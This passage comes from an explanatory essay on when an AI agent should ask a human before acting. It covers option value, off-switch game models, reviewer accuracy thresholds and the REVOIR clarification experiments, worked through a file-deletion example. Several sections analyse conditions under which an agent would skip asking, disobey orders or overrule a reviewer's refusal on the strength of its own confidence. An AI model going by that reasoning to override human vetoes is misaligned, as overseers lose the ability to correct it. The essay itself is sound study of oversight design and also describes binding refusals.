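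Corrections may also take less of the person's attention. Suppose she must answer every request, at a cost of 0.1, but only has to respond to a completed deletion if it was bad. With a one-hour review, acting first is then better if K is below about 1.16. This assumes she notices every bad deletion without checking the others.

People who use programming agents seem to move towards letting them act first and correcting them later. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, although the experienced users approved fewer steps in advance. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. In its wider business traffic, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would ask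 about once every 125 actions. Claude itself made these classifications and judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed a series of reversible edits that together led to an irreversible result.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists studied irreversible choices long before anyone built such agents. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and an article by Claude Henry from the same year. Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. A planner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, now or in a second period, and development is permanent. The planner won't know how the second-period benefits of the two uses compare until that period begins.

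Let B₁ and B₂ be the net benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. The two choices are worth:

- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]
- Preserve now and decide later: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

A planner who forgot that information was coming would choose the second-period use by its expected benefit today, and would value preservation at only B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. The shortfall is the option value:

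E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

This can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt. It also doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk.

In the deletion example, the first period is the wait for the answer and the second is everything after it. The option value is the value of a perfect answer multiplied by the delay factor, or δ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5δ. If δ is 0.8, an irreversible deletion gives up an option worth 0.40 to gain a head start worth 0.08. If the person can undo the deletion, the agent can act and still keep most of the option, giving up only 0.08K.

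Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, work through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use the plant to create a perennial crop, and clearing its habitat would make that impossible. The expected future benefits of developing the land were $3.111 billion, against $0.763 billion for preserving it. The option value, meaning the value of keeping the choice open, was still $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

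Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe option value as a shadow tax on development, so an irreversible action can still be justified if its immediate benefit is large enough. The case for waiting to learn more is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, like deleting a folder. When a planner can choose any amount of development, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour doing less at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours doing less in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

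### When only acting brings the information

In the land example, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, the planner can get the information only by developing, which strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether an offshore site holds enough oil to be worth extracting. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant case for conservation, since biologists can study a plant without clearing its habitat. If learning requires development, they argue, the right policy depends on how much development is needed.

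Suppose nobody remembers what the folder is for, and the only way to find out is to remove it and see whether anyone complains. An agent that is 80% sure the folder is unneeded would normally leave it alone, because deleting it is worth −0.2. But if any complaint would arrive within four and a half hours and restoring the folder is free, a trial deletion is worth 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.6. The trial remains worthwhile if K is below 3.75. The person can still approve the trial beforehand, but she can't tell the agent whether anyone will complain.

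Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree on the same question. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that gradual adoption is best. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely. Gans compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt the technology in that case.

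| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist if learning could change the later decision |
| From laboratory study | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Laboratory study is most like asking an overseer, because both provide information whether or not anyone acts. When adoption is reversible, an optimist has no reason to wait for laboratory results, just as an agent has no reason to wait for approval when K is zero.

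*Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2022) models both the benefit of acting early and the benefit of waiting. Each person decides when to take an irreversible step, such as buying a new model of electric car, and everyone who has taken it produces a continuing stream of public evidence. Acting sooner speeds up learning, while waiting lets a person decide with more evidence. Compared with a case where nobody learns, the best plan for society tends to involve more adoption when people are doubtful about the product and less when they are confident. People who decide for themselves consider the benefit of waiting but not the evidence their adoption would give others, so they adopt too slowly. A group of AI agents could likewise be too slow to try an untested action if each waited for the others to go first.

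### An assistant that allows for corrections

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares asking first with acting and being corrected later. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to estimate each quantity in the comparison.

REVOIR keeps a short list of what the user might want, written in ordinary language. In the question-answering tests, the model proposed five interpretations at each turn and could keep or drop earlier ones. It rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted the conversation, and REVOIR scaled the ratings into weights that add up to 1. These weights roughly approximate exact probabilities, which would require listing everything a user might mean.

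To value a question, REVOIR works through these steps:

1. The model writes five candidate questions.
2. For each question, it plays the part of the user under each interpretation and predicts the reply.
3. It revises its belief after each predicted reply, drafts the response it would then give, and scores that response against the revised interpretations.
4. REVOIR averages the scores and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the reply.

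The value of acting depends on whether the user can correct the result. If she can't, it is R, the expected score of the assistant's response under its present belief, minus any cost of reading it. If she can, REVOIR estimates the value as

R + (1 − w) × (R′ − C)

where w is the weight of the most likely interpretation, R′ is the expected score after a correction and C is the cost of writing one. The method uses 1 − w as a rough estimate of the chance that the user will need to correct the response. It asks only if the best question is worth more than acting.

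One user in the tests wanted to know who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Suppose an assistant gives these interpretations weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the effort of a reply or a correction subtracts 0.1. Asking which film the user means has an expected score of 0.9. If the first answer is final, answering now has an expected score of 0.6, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct it, the expected score of answering now is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer, because this saves the user a reply whenever the first guess is right. The calculation includes no delay, and a wrong answer does no lasting damage, so K is just the effort of making the correction.

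The first task used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. Another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version the assistant's answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could correct it up to five times. The baselines included answering directly, a standard method called ReAct in which the model reasons in text before each step, a vote among several ReAct samples, and a model trained to ask clarifying questions. Two more represented beliefs as REVOIR does but aimed to reduce uncertainty, whether or not that would improve the answer.

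With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and final answers, REVOIR scored up to 0.553 with about 5.6 questions, while direct answers scored 0.495. The baseline that aimed to reduce uncertainty while accounting for a penalty per question asked up to 9 questions and never scored above 0.540. A vote among 20 ReAct samples scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but processed more than three times as much text. REVOIR had the best balance of score and effort once the penalty per question exceeded 0.008 points.

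When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. Its total of questions and corrections fell in six of the seven cost settings, for example from 5.6 to 3.9 in the most generous one. The total rose for every other method. Those assistants could use the corrections they received, but they didn't reduce their questions enough to offset the corrections.

The second task, ADAPT, had an assistant prepare breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it began cooking, and the user could not correct it afterwards. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B for users whose preferences were absent from the training data and examples:

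| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Assistant told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

These results aren't due to the decision rule alone. The REVOIR scores in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, a version that weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, no better than ReAct.

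Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether extra reasoning would teach an ordinary assistant when to ask. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. The assistant asked less as the effort rose, and very rarely above the "low" setting, while its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the question. Gemini often avoided choosing between asking and guessing by listing the actors from several versions of the film, and the scoring did not penalize the extra length. These were all small models, so larger ones may behave differently. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that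 comparison doesn't show the effect of more reasoning on the same task.

The users in both tasks were language models too. For the first task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real people might make fewer corrections. REVOIR also kept most of its advantage when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the requests for clarification. But nobody had to stop work to answer, and the study estimated the burden on users from word counts instead of measuring people's time or annoyance. The simulated user also checked each answer against a written note of the intended question. A real person who had seen a clip of the 1994 remake might accept the name of the 1947 actor, and the assistant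 would never receive the correction its method depends on.

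## How accurate the human's answer must be

So far, the reviewer in the deletion example has always been right, but real reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer's accuracy, q, is the probability that she approves a good action, and we assume she rejects a bad one with the same probability. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has an accuracy of 0.5.

Let p be the chance that the action is good, and suppose that a good action gains 1 and a bad one loses L. Acting at once is then worth m = p − (1 − p)L. If the agent asks, a good action goes ahead with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so asking is worth

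δ[pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)L] − c

The delay factor applies to both terms because an action that goes ahead late brings its benefit or its harm late. When m is above zero, asking is at least as good as acting if

q ≥ [(m + c)/δ + (1 − p)L] / [p + (1 − p)L]

When m is below zero, the agent would stop if it didn't ask, so 0 replaces m. In the deletion example, p is 0.9 and L is 5, so asking for a free and instant answer is worthwhile if the answer's accuracy is at least 0.9/1.4, or 0.643. A reviewer who is wrong a third of the time meets this threshold.

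The requirement changes a great deal with the agent's confidence:

| Probability that the deletion is good | Least accuracy, free and instant answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 |
| 5/6 (about 0.833) | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.643 |
| 0.95 | 0.792 |
| 0.99 | 0.952 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 |

When the agent puts the probability that a deletion is good at 5/6, it is indifferent between acting and stopping, so a reviewer who is right more than half the time can help it decide. At 0.99, the reviewer has to be right more than 95% of the time, because most of her rejections would otherwise block good deletions. The same formula gives the 1.2% limit on errors in Neth's hotel example. That limit is strict because the hotels Alice would dislike were only slightly bad, so Rob had little to gain from her veto.

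A larger possible loss lowers the accuracy the reviewer needs. If the loss from a bad deletion were 8 instead of 5, the agent would still expect a small gain from acting, but the reviewer would need an accuracy of only 0.529.

### Trading speed for accuracy

A slow answer has to be more accurate than a fast one to be worth the wait. With value falling by 5% an hour, the deletion agent needs these accuracies:

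| Delay factor | Wait | Least accuracy, free question | Least accuracy, fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.643 | 0.714 |
| 0.95 | 1 hour | 0.658 | 0.733 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 hours | 0.714 | 0.804 |
| 0.67 | 8 hours | 0.783 | 0.890 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 hours | 0.929 | impossible |
| 0.444 | 16.2 hours | 1 | impossible |
| below 0.444 | longer | impossible | impossible |

The table shows how much more accurate the human's answer must be as the wait gets longer. For a free question, the first hour of waiting raises the required accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Near the end of the table, each extra hour raises it by about 3 points. Even a perfect answer comes too late after 16.2 hours, the waiting limit calculated earlier.

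A designer can also use the formula to choose between reviewers. Suppose a colleague who is right 80% of the time answers at once, while an expert who is right 95% of the time takes longer. Asking the colleague is worth 0.62 and asking the expert is worth 0.83δ, so the expert is the better choice if she replies within about 5.8 hours.

These figures assume that harm shrinks with delay as fast as benefit does. If losing a needed folder is equally bad however late it happens, the required accuracy rises from 0.714 to 0.738 at a delay factor of 0.8, and from 0.929 to 0.947 at a delay factor of 0.5.

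### Skipping a question and disobeying the answer

An agent that acts without asking may seem likely to ignore a refusal as well. The accuracy threshold shows when that is true.

Suppose the reviewer has said no. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the action is good is now p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]. Acting against her answer has a negative expected value if p(1 − q) is less than (1 − p)qL, which rearranges to

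q > p / [p + (1 − p)L]

This is also the threshold for asking when there is no fee or delay. In the deletion example, a refusal from someone with an accuracy of 0.643 lowers the agent's belief from 0.9 to 5/6, where it is indifferent between deleting the folder and not deleting it. If her accuracy is only 0.6, the belief falls to 0.857, and the agent would still prefer to delete the folder. Her answer can't change its choice, so it has no reason to ask.

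If asking involves a fee or a delay, the agent should sometimes act without asking, even though it should obey the reviewer if she objects. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and takes four and a half hours to reply. According to the table, she would have to be right at least 71.4% of the time for asking to be worthwhile, so the agent should delete the folder without asking. But if she happens to notice what it is doing and tells it to stop, the chance that the deletion is good falls to 0.79 and going ahead is worth about −0.24, so the agent should stop. The delay no longer matters because she has already answered.

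Fees and delays raise the accuracy a reviewer needs to be worth asking, but not the accuracy needed to be worth obeying. An agent that finds a question worth asking will therefore also want to follow the answer, unless it learns something else in the meantime. Whether it would disobey depends only on its confidence, the stakes and how accurate it thinks the reviewer is. An agent that is 99% confident would overrule any reviewer it thought less than 95.2% accurate, even if its confidence was unfounded.

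A designer can avoid this by making refusals binding. In the example, if the agent has to ask a reviewer with an accuracy of 0.6 and follow her answer, the expected value of each deletion falls from 0.4 to 0.34. The designer may well accept that loss of 0.06 for a veto that still works when the agent's confidence is misplaced.

### Mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals

A reviewer's overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how useful her answers are. In the example, a reviewer who approves everything would be right about 90% of deletions, but her answers would be worth nothing. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time about both good and bad deletions makes three times as many mistakes, yet asking her is worth 0.48, compared with 0.4 for acting without asking.

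*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows for this difference. In its model, the human chooses the better option with some probability and the worse one otherwise, and the probability can differ between good and bad actions. Standard game theory assumes every player is rational, so the paper treats a mistaken human as a rational one with the opposite utility function. The robot is randomly matched with either the true human, who shares its interests, or her opposite, who plays against it.

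Either human's best move depends only on whether the action is good or bad, so the paper can group all the possible utilities into these two cases. The five statistics that determine the robot's choice are:

- the probability that the action is good, p
- the average gain from a good action, G
- the average loss from a bad action, L
- the probability that the human approves a good action, q₊
- the probability that she rejects a bad one, q₋

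Acting is better than a free and instant question when

p(1 − q₊)G > (1 − p)q₋L

The left side is the value of the good actions the reviewer would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm she would prevent. (The printed theorem has the wrong probability in one term, but its proof has the right one.) In the deletion example, a reviewer who catches every bad deletion is worth asking even if she rejects up to 56% of the good ones. A reviewer who never rejects a good deletion is worth asking even if she catches only a few of the bad ones.

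The five statistics are enough only if the reviewer's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, although the paper presents its solution as covering any pattern of human error. Suppose half of the bad deletions lose 1 and half lose 9, for the same average of 5. If the reviewer catches all the large losses and half of the small ones, she rejects 75% of bad deletions. With these averages, the formula gives an expected loss from mistaken approvals of 0.1 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.125. The true figure is 0.025, because every bad deletion she approves loses only 1.

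### A human who is more careful when more is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this kind of reviewer, whom they call noisily rational. She approves an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her answers approach coin tosses. For any β in between, she is close to a coin toss when U is near zero but rarely wrong when a lot is at stake. In the deletion example, where a good action gains 1 and a bad one loses 5, a free and instant question gives these results:

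| β | Approves a good deletion | Approves a bad deletion | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 62% | 8% | 0.52 |
| 3.87 | 56% | 22% | 0.40 |
| no limit (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

Asking remains worthwhile until β reaches about 3.87. At that point, she is right about only 59% of deletions overall, which would be too few to justify asking if she were equally accurate about good and bad ones.

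Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the robot has a bell-curve belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They plot Δ, the robot's incentive to wait, for different combinations of σ and β. Δ is highest when the robot is uncertain and the human is nearly rational, and lowest when the robot is confident and the human is erratic. When Δ is below zero, the robot acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. If μ is zero, waiting is always best, since acting and stopping look equally good and even a slightly informative answer helps.

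Their second theorem explains these plots:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the human's chance of approval rises as the action improves, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of overrides that respond to the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides came at random. If μ and β are both 1, the robot should wait only if σ is at least about 1.4, which means a 24% chance that the action is harmful. The deletion agent should ask the same human at a 10% chance of harm, because she would almost never approve a loss of 5, whereas the bell curve's bad outcomes are mostly mild and she often gets those wrong.

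The paper's example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the child could hardly tell whether it was driving badly, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

The toddler example also shows a weakness in the formula, because a small child is no more reliable when the danger is greater. People take more care over an important action only if they notice that it is important. Someone who doesn't know that a folder holds the only copy of a contract will treat it like any other folder. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* also argues that both the bell-curve beliefs and the formula's pattern of error are often unnatural. A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on how busy she is, which the formula leaves out.

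A designer could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it waits even for a poor reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version where the robot receives a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences. The robot had more incentive to wait when it was more uncertain, but it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

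### When obedience costs value

Sometimes a human gives an instruction the agent didn't ask for, and the agent only has to decide whether to follow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step. The human knows how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, but she sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to infer her preferences from her orders. A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is its expected reward minus that of a robot that always obeys.

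If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. An obedient robot can't do better than the human's own decisions, but one that has learned her preferences can correct her mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot's advantage over an obedient one grew over time and it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. If the human makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying some orders, but it learns her preferences more slowly.

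The results are less favourable to autonomy when the robot's model is wrong. For example, a deletion agent might consider only the size and age of files, while Alice also cares about legal records. Her orders to keep large, old files would look like mistakes, so the agent would underestimate her accuracy and start to overrule her. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is much safer than giving it too few.

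"Should Robots be Obedient?" recommends an approximation over the theoretically best robot. The approximation uses maximum likelihood, meaning it chooses the preferences that make the human's past orders most probable. This robot follows her first order whenever any robot that acts on inferred preferences would. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how erratic she is, as long as her errors fit the noisily rational pattern. The theoretically best robot offers neither guarantee.

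The first property provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it infers from each order alone would lead it to the same action. With the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot's features can't explain even a single order, so it should continue to obey. In simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm those with complete models. But the simulated human made only random errors, which favoured the test. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't behave this way, and they want robots to err on the side of obedience for now.

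### Why a little accuracy may be worth nothing

In the deletion example, if the reviewer is equally accurate about good and bad actions, lowering her fee can't make up for accuracy below 64.3%. Raising her accuracy from 50% to 64.3% adds nothing, because up to that point the agent does at least as well by acting without asking. Raising it by the same amount again, to 78.6%, adds 0.2.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when an agent has only a few options, each is best over a range of beliefs. If the agent's belief lies inside one of these ranges, information that moves it only slightly won't change the choice.

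In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a related result that also covers choices along a continuous scale. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of information, meaning the benefit of one more small unit, is zero when the agent has none. A very weak signal only slightly changes the action the agent would take without information, and a slight change near the best action makes almost no difference. For example, suppose an agent must guess a number and its penalty is the square of its error. If both the number and the signal follow bell curves, a signal with a correlation of 0.1 with the number reduces the expected penalty by 1%, while a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 4%.

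Information that is useful at all must then have increasing returns over some range. According to *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), nobody buys a small quantity of information, and as the price falls, demand jumps at a certain price instead of rising smoothly. If the result applied to oversight, designers would do best to pay for a good reviewer or do without one.

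The original proof covers a finite number of possible states and signals. It also requires signals to become informative gradually as their quantity increases from zero, and the agent's best action to change continuously. Chade and Schlee extend the result to more general settings and show that changing the units of information can't remove the problem. But they regard the result's conditions as strong, and give examples where the first small amount of information is valuable, two of which are relevant to oversight.

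One exception is a signal that is rare but conclusive. Suppose a reviewer objects only when she finds proof that somebody needs the folder. She catches 5% of the bad deletions but never rejects a good one. Her answers are then worth 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so asking her is worthwhile if she answers instantly, even with a fee of 0.01.

The other exception is an agent that starts out indifferent between its options, which happens at a belief of 5/6. Even a reviewer who is right 51% of the time then adds a little value. A designer with only weak reviewers could therefore save them for close decisions.

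*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a condition, depending only on the source of information, under which the first small amount of information is worthless to every decision maker. If a source doesn't meet the condition, the first small amount has value for at least one decision, under general assumptions.

Whitmeyer reaches a more optimistic conclusion by measuring information differently, by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs. One such measure is the expected fall in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If each quantity of information comes in the form that helps the decision most, the first unit always has positive value, and each further unit is worth no more than the one before. If an adversary chooses the least helpful form, the first unit is almost always worthless.

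The deletion example shows how much the form matters. By the entropy measure, a reviewer who is right 64.3% of the time about both kinds of deletion provides about 0.022 bits of information per answer, and so does one who catches only 6.4% of the bad deletions but never rejects a good one. Yet the first reviewer's answers are worth nothing, while the second's are worth 0.032 each. A reviewer with little time for each request therefore does better to look for one decisive reason to refuse than to form a vague impression of the whole plan. This assumes that she can recognize a decisive reason, since false alarms about good deletions would quickly cancel the benefit.

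### A rational human who lacks information

In the computer example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a rational user and her assistant each lack information that the other has. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has code that would delete some files. This is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The user knows only the version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

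| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 could gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she could gain 5 or lose 1, so she approves. The average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. She approves one of the two good combinations and rejects one of the two bad ones, so her accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Asking her is still better than always running the code, which averages 0.5, because she is right in the cases with the largest gain and the largest loss.

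The assistant's best plan is to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. If it asked about legacy code, the human would approve it only on version 2.0, where it fails. This plan raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this plan, the assistant also signals that its code is modern when it asks.

The paper proves that if the human knows everything the AI knows, there is a best plan in which the AI always asks, and if the AI knows everything the human knows, there is one in which it never asks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can mean the AI should ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who knows only the first digit refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, and the assistant does best to ask every time. Once she knows the full number, she also approves on 1.1, which is right for one type of code but wrong for the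 other. The assistant then stops asking about the type she gets wrong, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user what it knows. If it can tell her everything, there is again a best plan in which it always asks. But a limited message can make it ask less. In the paper's example, the assistant can find itself in one of three situations. Two are rare and have high stakes, and the third is common and has low stakes. If each rare situation has a probability of 1%, the best plans are:

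| Messages the assistant can choose from | How often it asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | always | 7.5 |
| Two | 2% of the time | 9.75 |
| Three | always | 10.25 |

Without messages, the user can't tell the three situations apart, so the safest plan is for her to decide every time and approve an action only if it would be good in all of them. With two messages, the assistant can tell her which of the two rare situations has come up. If it also asked her in the common situation, it would have to reuse one of those messages, and she couldn't tell which of two situations that message meant. It therefore acts alone in the common situation and accepts some small losses. With three messages, it can describe every situation and leave all the decisions to her.

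Adding messages never lowers the best payoff the two players can achieve, so the drop in questions does no harm as measured by their shared payoff. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cautions that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. If it omits something, an assistant that asks 2% of the time gives the person few chances to object.

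## Asking more than once

So far, the agent has asked one question and then decided. But a reviewer who is right 80% of the time leaves some doubt, so the agent could ask a second person, or a third. After each answer, it has to judge whether it knows enough to decide.

### Buying evidence until there is enough

Statisticians took up this problem during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture from an online economics course, recounts how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method was to fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and judge a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced officer would often see long before the end that one design was better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then government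 analysts, couldn't completely solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

In Wald's solution, the tester can accept the hypothesis, reject it or take another observation after every observation so far. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended the analysis to a choice among several actions, with a penalty for choosing badly and a penalty for each observation. The deletion agent can likewise delete the folder, drop the plan or ask again.

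The best rule consists of two beliefs. The agent stops below the lower one, acts above the upper one and asks again in between. The reasoning goes as follows, with p as the probability that the deletion is good:

1. Take any plan for asking questions and responding to the answers. It has one average payoff if the deletion is good and another if it is bad, so its expected value, plotted against p, is a straight line.
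2. At each belief, the agent can pick whichever plan has the highest line. The top edge of many straight lines is a curve that bends upwards.
3. When p is 0 or 1, no answer can teach the agent anything, so asking is worse than deciding at once by at least the fee, c.
4. Between 0 and 5/6, the best immediate choice is to stop, which is worth 0. A curve that starts below 0 and bends upwards can cross 0 only once, so there is a single belief at which asking becomes better than stopping.
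5. Between 5/6 and 1, the best immediate choice is to act. Its value is also a straight line, so the same argument gives a single belief at which acting becomes better than asking.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* gives a version of this proof in terms of losses. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, proved the property behind it in a much more general setting that allows infinitely many possible decisions. The two thresholds don't change as the agent asks more questions, because it can't recover the fees it has already paid. Wald and Wolfowitz had shown earlier that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this rule.

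Suppose the deletion agent can consult any number of reviewers. Each has an accuracy of 0.8 and answers instantly for a fee of 0.05, and their mistakes are independent.

| Questions allowed | Stop if the belief is below | Act if the belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Any number | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Being able to ask again greatly widens the range of beliefs at which asking is worthwhile, because an answer can be useful even if it doesn't settle the matter alone. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.9 that the deletion is good. It should delete the folder once approvals outnumber rejections by two, leave it alone once rejections outnumber approvals by three, and keep asking until then. This takes 3.3 questions on average, blocks 1.5% of the good deletions and lets through 6% of the bad ones. After fees, it is worth 0.69, compared with 0.57 for a single question and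 0.4 for acting at once. The extra questions would add much less if every reviewer made the same mistake because of a misleading folder name.

A higher fee narrows the region. When QuantEcon doubled the fee for each observation in a simulation, the decision maker took fewer observations and was right less often. In the deletion example, the region disappears at a fee of 0.5, and even perfect reviewers wouldn't be worth asking at a fee above 5/6.

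### How intensively to inquire

In Wald's problem, every observation costs the same and delay has no cost. Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, drop both assumptions. Their decision maker discounts the future at a rate r and chooses at every moment an intensity n, which is roughly the number of observations per unit of time. Gathering information at intensity n costs c(n) per unit of time. This cost is strictly convex, so each extra observation in the same period costs more than the one before. For example, a laboratory that speeds up its research may have to hire less able people, and teams that work at the same time may duplicate each other's results.

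Let v be the value of the whole problem at the current belief. Inquiry at intensity n brings a benefit of nB per unit of time, where

B = ½p²(1 − p)²ζ²v″(p)

Here ζ measures how clear the signals are, and v″ is the curvature of v, or how much the decision maker gains when its belief moves. Waiting costs rv per unit of time, because the final payoff comes later. While the inquiry continues, the best intensity has to bring in exactly enough to cover that cost, so rv is the largest possible value of nB − c(n). At that intensity, one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so c′(n) = B. Substituting this for B gives

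nc′(n) − c(n) = rv

Moscarini and Smith compare the left-hand side to a firm's profit from producing information and selling it to itself. The right-hand side is the cost of delaying the decision. The inquiry ends when v is no higher than the value of deciding immediately.

Because the cost is convex, the left-hand side grows with n, so an agent should inquire more intensively when its problem is more valuable. For example, if c(n) = n², the condition becomes n = √(rv), and the agent should inquire about 1.4 times as intensively when its problem is worth 0.8 as when it is worth 0.4.

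This is surprising because information adds the most value when the agent is most undecided, which is at a belief of 5/6 in the deletion example. But an impatient decision maker prefers to put off expensive inquiry until a final decision is near, and delay loses the most value when a large payoff is close. When stopping is worth 0, as it is for the deletion agent, the intensity of inquiry rises as the belief moves towards acting and falls as it moves towards stopping. If both final decisions have large payoffs, intensity can rise towards either one. Moscarini and Smith give the example of drug development, where US rules require three successive phases of clinical trials, each larger than the last.

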